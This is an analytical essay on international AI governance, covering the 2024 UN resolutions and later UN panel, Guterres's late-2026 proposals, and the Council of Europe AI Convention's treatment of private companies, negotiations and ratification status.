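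China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its "positive role" (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*). Bloomberg (2024), however, called the Chinese text "largely symbolic" and saw the resolutions as part of a contest for influence.

Fu also wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI. The text supports such a role only in "international development cooperation", which was easier for Washington to accept.

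At the same press conference, Fu attacked an American plan to restrict investment in Chinese AI and computer chips. He argued that the plan did not foster the "inclusive business environment" that the new resolution called for. The March resolution already contained almost the same phrase, in a paragraph on cooperation with the private sector. Both governments had therefore endorsed the principle twice but disagreed about what it ruled out. The US Treasury issued its final investment rule that October.

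### Was it a worldwide baseline?

Sullivan claimed in March that the world now had "a baseline set of principles" for AI. The best evidence for this is the resolution proposed by China, a rival of the United States. It reaffirms the American resolution and copies most of its definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but leaves out the words "privacy preserving", "sustainable development oriented" and "responsible".

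Governments can agree on wording more easily than on standards. The Assembly left each government to interpret its own duties, so China could co-sponsor a resolution on human rights without changing its 2023 rules on generative AI, which prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system.

The criticism that the resolution was too general to change conduct is therefore mostly right, at least for the large powers. The resolution may have had more influence on smaller states that were drafting their first AI policies, but this is hard to measure without progress reports from governments. Sullivan's claim holds for the vocabulary of later UN texts but not for the testing or control of frontier models, on which the Assembly set no common standard.

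### The Compact, the panel and the dialogue

In his final address to the UN, in September 2024, Biden said that AI carried "profound risks" as well as great scientific promise, Just Security reported. UN members also adopted the Global Digital Compact that month, and the United States joined the consensus. The Assembly had said in its March resolution that it looked forward to the Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. Governments committed in the Compact to creating an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it.

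Negotiations on the details began in New York in January 2025, the month Trump took office. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a June draft that restricted the work to non-military AI, as the American resolution had done, and let the panel report to the Assembly up to twice a year. The Assembly established both the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. No government called for a vote on that text.

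The United States soon made its opposition public. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

The administration's main argument is that nations should decide for themselves how to govern AI, and that the UN has neither the mandate nor the competence to do it for them. It also fears that authoritarian governments could use international bodies to spread their methods of control.

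Biden's diplomats had also feared that authoritarian governments would shape UN texts. Thomas-Greenfield told Axios in 2023 that her team used AI to search UN proposals for language those governments had slipped in. The diplomats stayed in the negotiations and contested the wording. If the United States withdraws from such negotiations, China and others will more easily shape the texts.

The sovereignty objection is weak against the panel and the dialogue themselves, since neither can regulate anyone. UN Secretary-General António Guterres describes the panel as a way to give all countries the same evidence and the dialogue as a way to give them all a voice. Countries without large AI companies also have sovereignty to protect, because models built abroad affect their citizens, as Harris had argued in London, and their governments have little say over how companies build those models.

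### Guterres's call for a global framework

The objection is stronger against what Guterres proposed next. On 23 November 2026, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, he urged governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

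He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed shared regional pools of computer chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power.

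The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). This was much closer to the Bletchley agenda than the 2024 resolution had been. On military uses, which the resolution had excluded, he called for urgent negotiations on a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons and said that only humans should ever decide to use nuclear weapons.

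Guterres compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which in his view earned public trust because governments held their makers to account. The comparison is reasonable, but national regulators do most of the oversight in those fields, even where international bodies set common standards. A similar framework for AI would therefore depend heavily on the US government, because many of the leading AI companies are American.

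The Trump administration has preferred a different approach. In September 2026, Trump convened technology executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade the United States or build the framework without it.

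## The Council of Europe convention on AI

On 5 September 2024, in Vilnius, the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It was the first binding international treaty on AI, whereas the Bletchley Declaration and the UN resolution created no legal duties. The convention binds only governments that ratify it, which means formally accepting it after signing, and the United States has not done so.

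### How the United States joined the talks

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949. It is separate from the European Union, though all 27 EU countries belong to it. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Countries outside Europe have joined some of its other treaties. The United States, for example, ratified its convention on cybercrime in 2006.

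The Council's members began studying a possible AI treaty in 2019 and set up a committee to negotiate one in 2022. They allowed non-members that shared the organisation's values to take part. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists eleven non-member states that did so: the United States, Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. The European Commission negotiated for the EU.

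The non-members had no vote. The United States and the Commission still dominated the talks, according to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), which draws on seven interviews, mostly with people involved in the negotiations. Biden's officials wanted democracies to agree on how governments should and should not use AI, partly in response to China.

The Americans also wanted the treaty to cover national security, reasoning that governments with poor human rights records would then find it hard to join. The Commission could not agree, because EU governments had insisted on keeping security out of the EU's own AI Act. However, the Europeans wanted the treaty to be stricter on private companies than the Americans did.

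Negotiators finished the text in March 2024, and the Council's Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May.

### What governments would have to do

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce the whole treaty. Governments that ratify it accept seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Each government implements them "in a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system". The drafters wanted governments to apply the human rights they already recognise to AI, at every stage from a system's design to its retirement, and did not intend to create new ones.

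The later chapters require governments to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These must include monitoring, written records and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. Each government must also consider whether some uses call for a ban or moratorium, but it decides for itself which ones do.

When an AI system significantly affects people's rights, governments must ensure that there is a record of how the system works and how it is used. Those people must be able to get enough information to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". They must also be able to complain to a competent authority. Where appropriate, governments must also seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

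Every country that joins the convention needs at least one body to oversee compliance, with enough independence, powers, expertise and money to do so. According to the explanatory report, this body can be part of a government department if it has sufficient distance from the people it supervises.

International supervision is lighter. Governments report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot impose penalties. A country can leave with about three months' notice.

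The treaty has three exclusions:

- Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- National defence is outside the treaty altogether.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also outside, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

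The research exclusion probably covers most laboratory work on frontier models before their release, which is when the US AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. But according to the explanatory report, once a developer makes a system available, its design and development should in principle also comply with the convention.

### Article 3 and private companies

Article 3 sets out whose use of AI the treaty covers. Under its first half, each government "shall apply this Convention" to public authorities, including regional and city governments, and to private actors working on their behalf.

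For all other private actors, each government must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must state its choice in a formal declaration when it signs or ratifies, and can change that choice later. According to the explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, these other measures can be administrative or even voluntary, so a government may not need to pass any new law.

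Recruitment is one of the uses the drafters had in mind. Suppose a government agency and a private retailer in the same country buy the same program to score job applications and reject the lowest scorers.

The agency's use falls under the first half of Article 3. The government must make sure that someone checks the program for discrimination, keeps records and watches for problems. If the program significantly affects applicants' rights, a rejected applicant must be able to learn enough about it to contest the decision, and must have somewhere to complain. These rules would still apply if the agency hired a recruitment firm to run the program, because the firm would be acting on the agency's behalf. The agency might still argue that its staff made the decision and the score barely influenced them, since each government defines "substantially informed" for itself.

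The retailer's position depends on its government's declaration. Norway chose to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, so applicants to a Norwegian retailer should get the same protections as applicants to the agency. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", so its government could rely on existing discrimination law or a voluntary code, and a rejected applicant might have no right to find out how the program produced the score. The government would still have to address the risk in some way and report to the Conference on what it had done.

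A federal country can also reserve the right to take on obligations only as far as its division of powers allows, as long as the treaty applies to its central government. If the United States ratified on those terms, the treaty would cover a federal agency using the program. For matters that the Constitution leaves to the states, the federal government would only have to recommend the rules to state governments.

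### Who wanted the choice

The United States pressed hardest to leave private companies out of the treaty by default. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) quotes an American proposal that would have limited the treaty to AI used "by or on behalf of the Party" and let each government decide whether to add private companies. Treaties more often let countries opt out of rules that otherwise apply. An opt-in system would have spared governments the embarrassment of publicly exempting their companies.

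The EU wanted the treaty to cover private companies by default. In January 2024 the talks deadlocked over this, and the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). Of the five, only the United Kingdom was a member of the Council of Europe.

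According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024), European governments wanted the support of the United States, home to the leading AI companies, but feared that letting it exempt those companies would fundamentally weaken the treaty. Germany, France and several other EU countries eventually put wide membership ahead of strict rules. This made little difference within the EU, where the AI Act would bind companies anyway.

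Hoxtell concludes that the American opt-in approach prevailed. That is mostly right, but the Commission also won a requirement that every government address the private sector to some extent and declare how it will do so.

Critics thought this was far too little. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions and was part of the EU delegation, warned before the final meeting that the draft could be a "missed opportunity". It objected that limiting the scope to public bodies contradicted the plan for a cross-sector treaty, according to CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty*. Equinet (2024), a network of national equality bodies, complained that negotiators had dropped the preparatory committee's agreed protections against private-sector harms. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly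 (PACE) welcomed the draft but regretted its unequal treatment of public and private actors.

Civil society groups had wider complaints. EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* criticised the imprecise wording of governments' duties and doubted that anyone could enforce them. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, objected that governments could use AI out of sight "under the umbrella of 'national security'". The groups had little chance to change the text because governments excluded them from the drafting sessions.

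AlgorithmWatch suspected that corporate lobbying had helped weaken both the Convention and the AI Act. The record of the treaty talks gives this limited support. Hoxtell found that company representatives said little and came to far fewer meetings after July 2023, because American firms expected no new rules from the treaty and European firms already faced the AI Act. Companies may have lobbied governments at home, but in the talks the United States and its allies were already arguing for what the companies wanted.

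The American case rested partly on law. Biden could instruct federal agencies and set terms for their contractors, but Congress had not passed a general law on private companies' use of AI, and his negotiators did not want to agree to such rules before Congress did. The obstacle was more political than constitutional, since Congress could have approved a stronger treaty and passed laws to carry it out. But Congress showed little sign of doing so, and a treaty the United States could not carry out would have been worth little to the Europeans.

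The other argument was that looser terms would attract more countries. All five governments that had threatened to stay out did sign, which is some evidence for it, but none had ratified by late October 2026. The Europeans had therefore accepted weaker rules for companies without yet gaining a binding commitment from the governments that had demanded them.

### What the American signature did

Nine countries and the EU signed the convention in Vilnius on the first day it was open for signature. The countries were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the United States. Signing expressed American support and made the United States eligible to ratify, but did not oblige it to assess risks, provide remedies, set up an oversight body or report to anyone.

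Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention either, but it accepts much of that convention as customary law.

This duty is hard to breach because the Convention leaves governments so much freedom. Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110, for instance, probably did not breach it, because the Convention does not require any particular policy on federal agencies' use of AI. A programme that used AI to suppress political opponents would be a much clearer breach.

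Two-thirds of the senators present must usually approve a treaty before the president can ratify it. The cybercrime convention went through this process, and the United States ratified it nearly five years after signing it. The American Society of International Law published a comment stating that the AI treaty would also need a vote in the legislature.

Seeking the Senate's consent is the most likely course, but there are others. Congress can approve an international agreement by simple majorities in both houses. A president can also join one without a new vote if existing law already allows the government to meet its obligations, as Barack Obama did with the Minamata Convention on mercury in 2013. The narrow American position on Article 3 might have made this second route easier to defend for the AI treaty, because it limited the firmest duties to the government's own use of AI. But senators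 would probably have objected to a president joining a human rights treaty without their consent.

### One ratification by October 2026

Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, must ratify the Convention before it can enter into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification on 23 October 2026.

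| Group | Signatories | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | None |
| Other states | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None |
| European Union | Signed for its 27 member states | 15 May 2026 |

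The Convention is therefore not in force. Even if four more governments had ratified the day after that count, the waiting period would have lasted until February 2027.

The EU's ratification counts towards the five needed for the convention to take effect, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. EU member states cannot supply those three because the subject falls within the EU's exclusive powers and only the EU will join, as eucrim's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* explains. At least three of the other 19 Council members must therefore ratify, and 15 of those 19 have signed. Switzerland is discussing its path to ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026).

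The United States has neither ratified the Convention nor withdrawn its signature since January 2025. It has not filed a declaration on private companies, though it would not have to until it ratified. In September 2026 the Council of Europe still listed it as a signatory. Canada and Japan, which had backed the American position in the talks, signed on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit, whose declaration the United States did not sign.

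Hoxtell considers American ratification "highly unlikely" under Trump. Withdrawing the signature would take only a letter. George W. Bush's administration sent one in 2002 about the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, and Trump's did the same in 2019 for the Arms Trade Treaty. Leaving this signature in place is weak evidence of support, since it requires almost no effort from the administration. While the signature stands, a later president could seek ratification without signing again.

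If the Convention enters into force before then, the governments that have ratified it will have a year to agree on the Conference's rules. They will decide how much countries must disclose about their use of AI, and the United States will have no vote.
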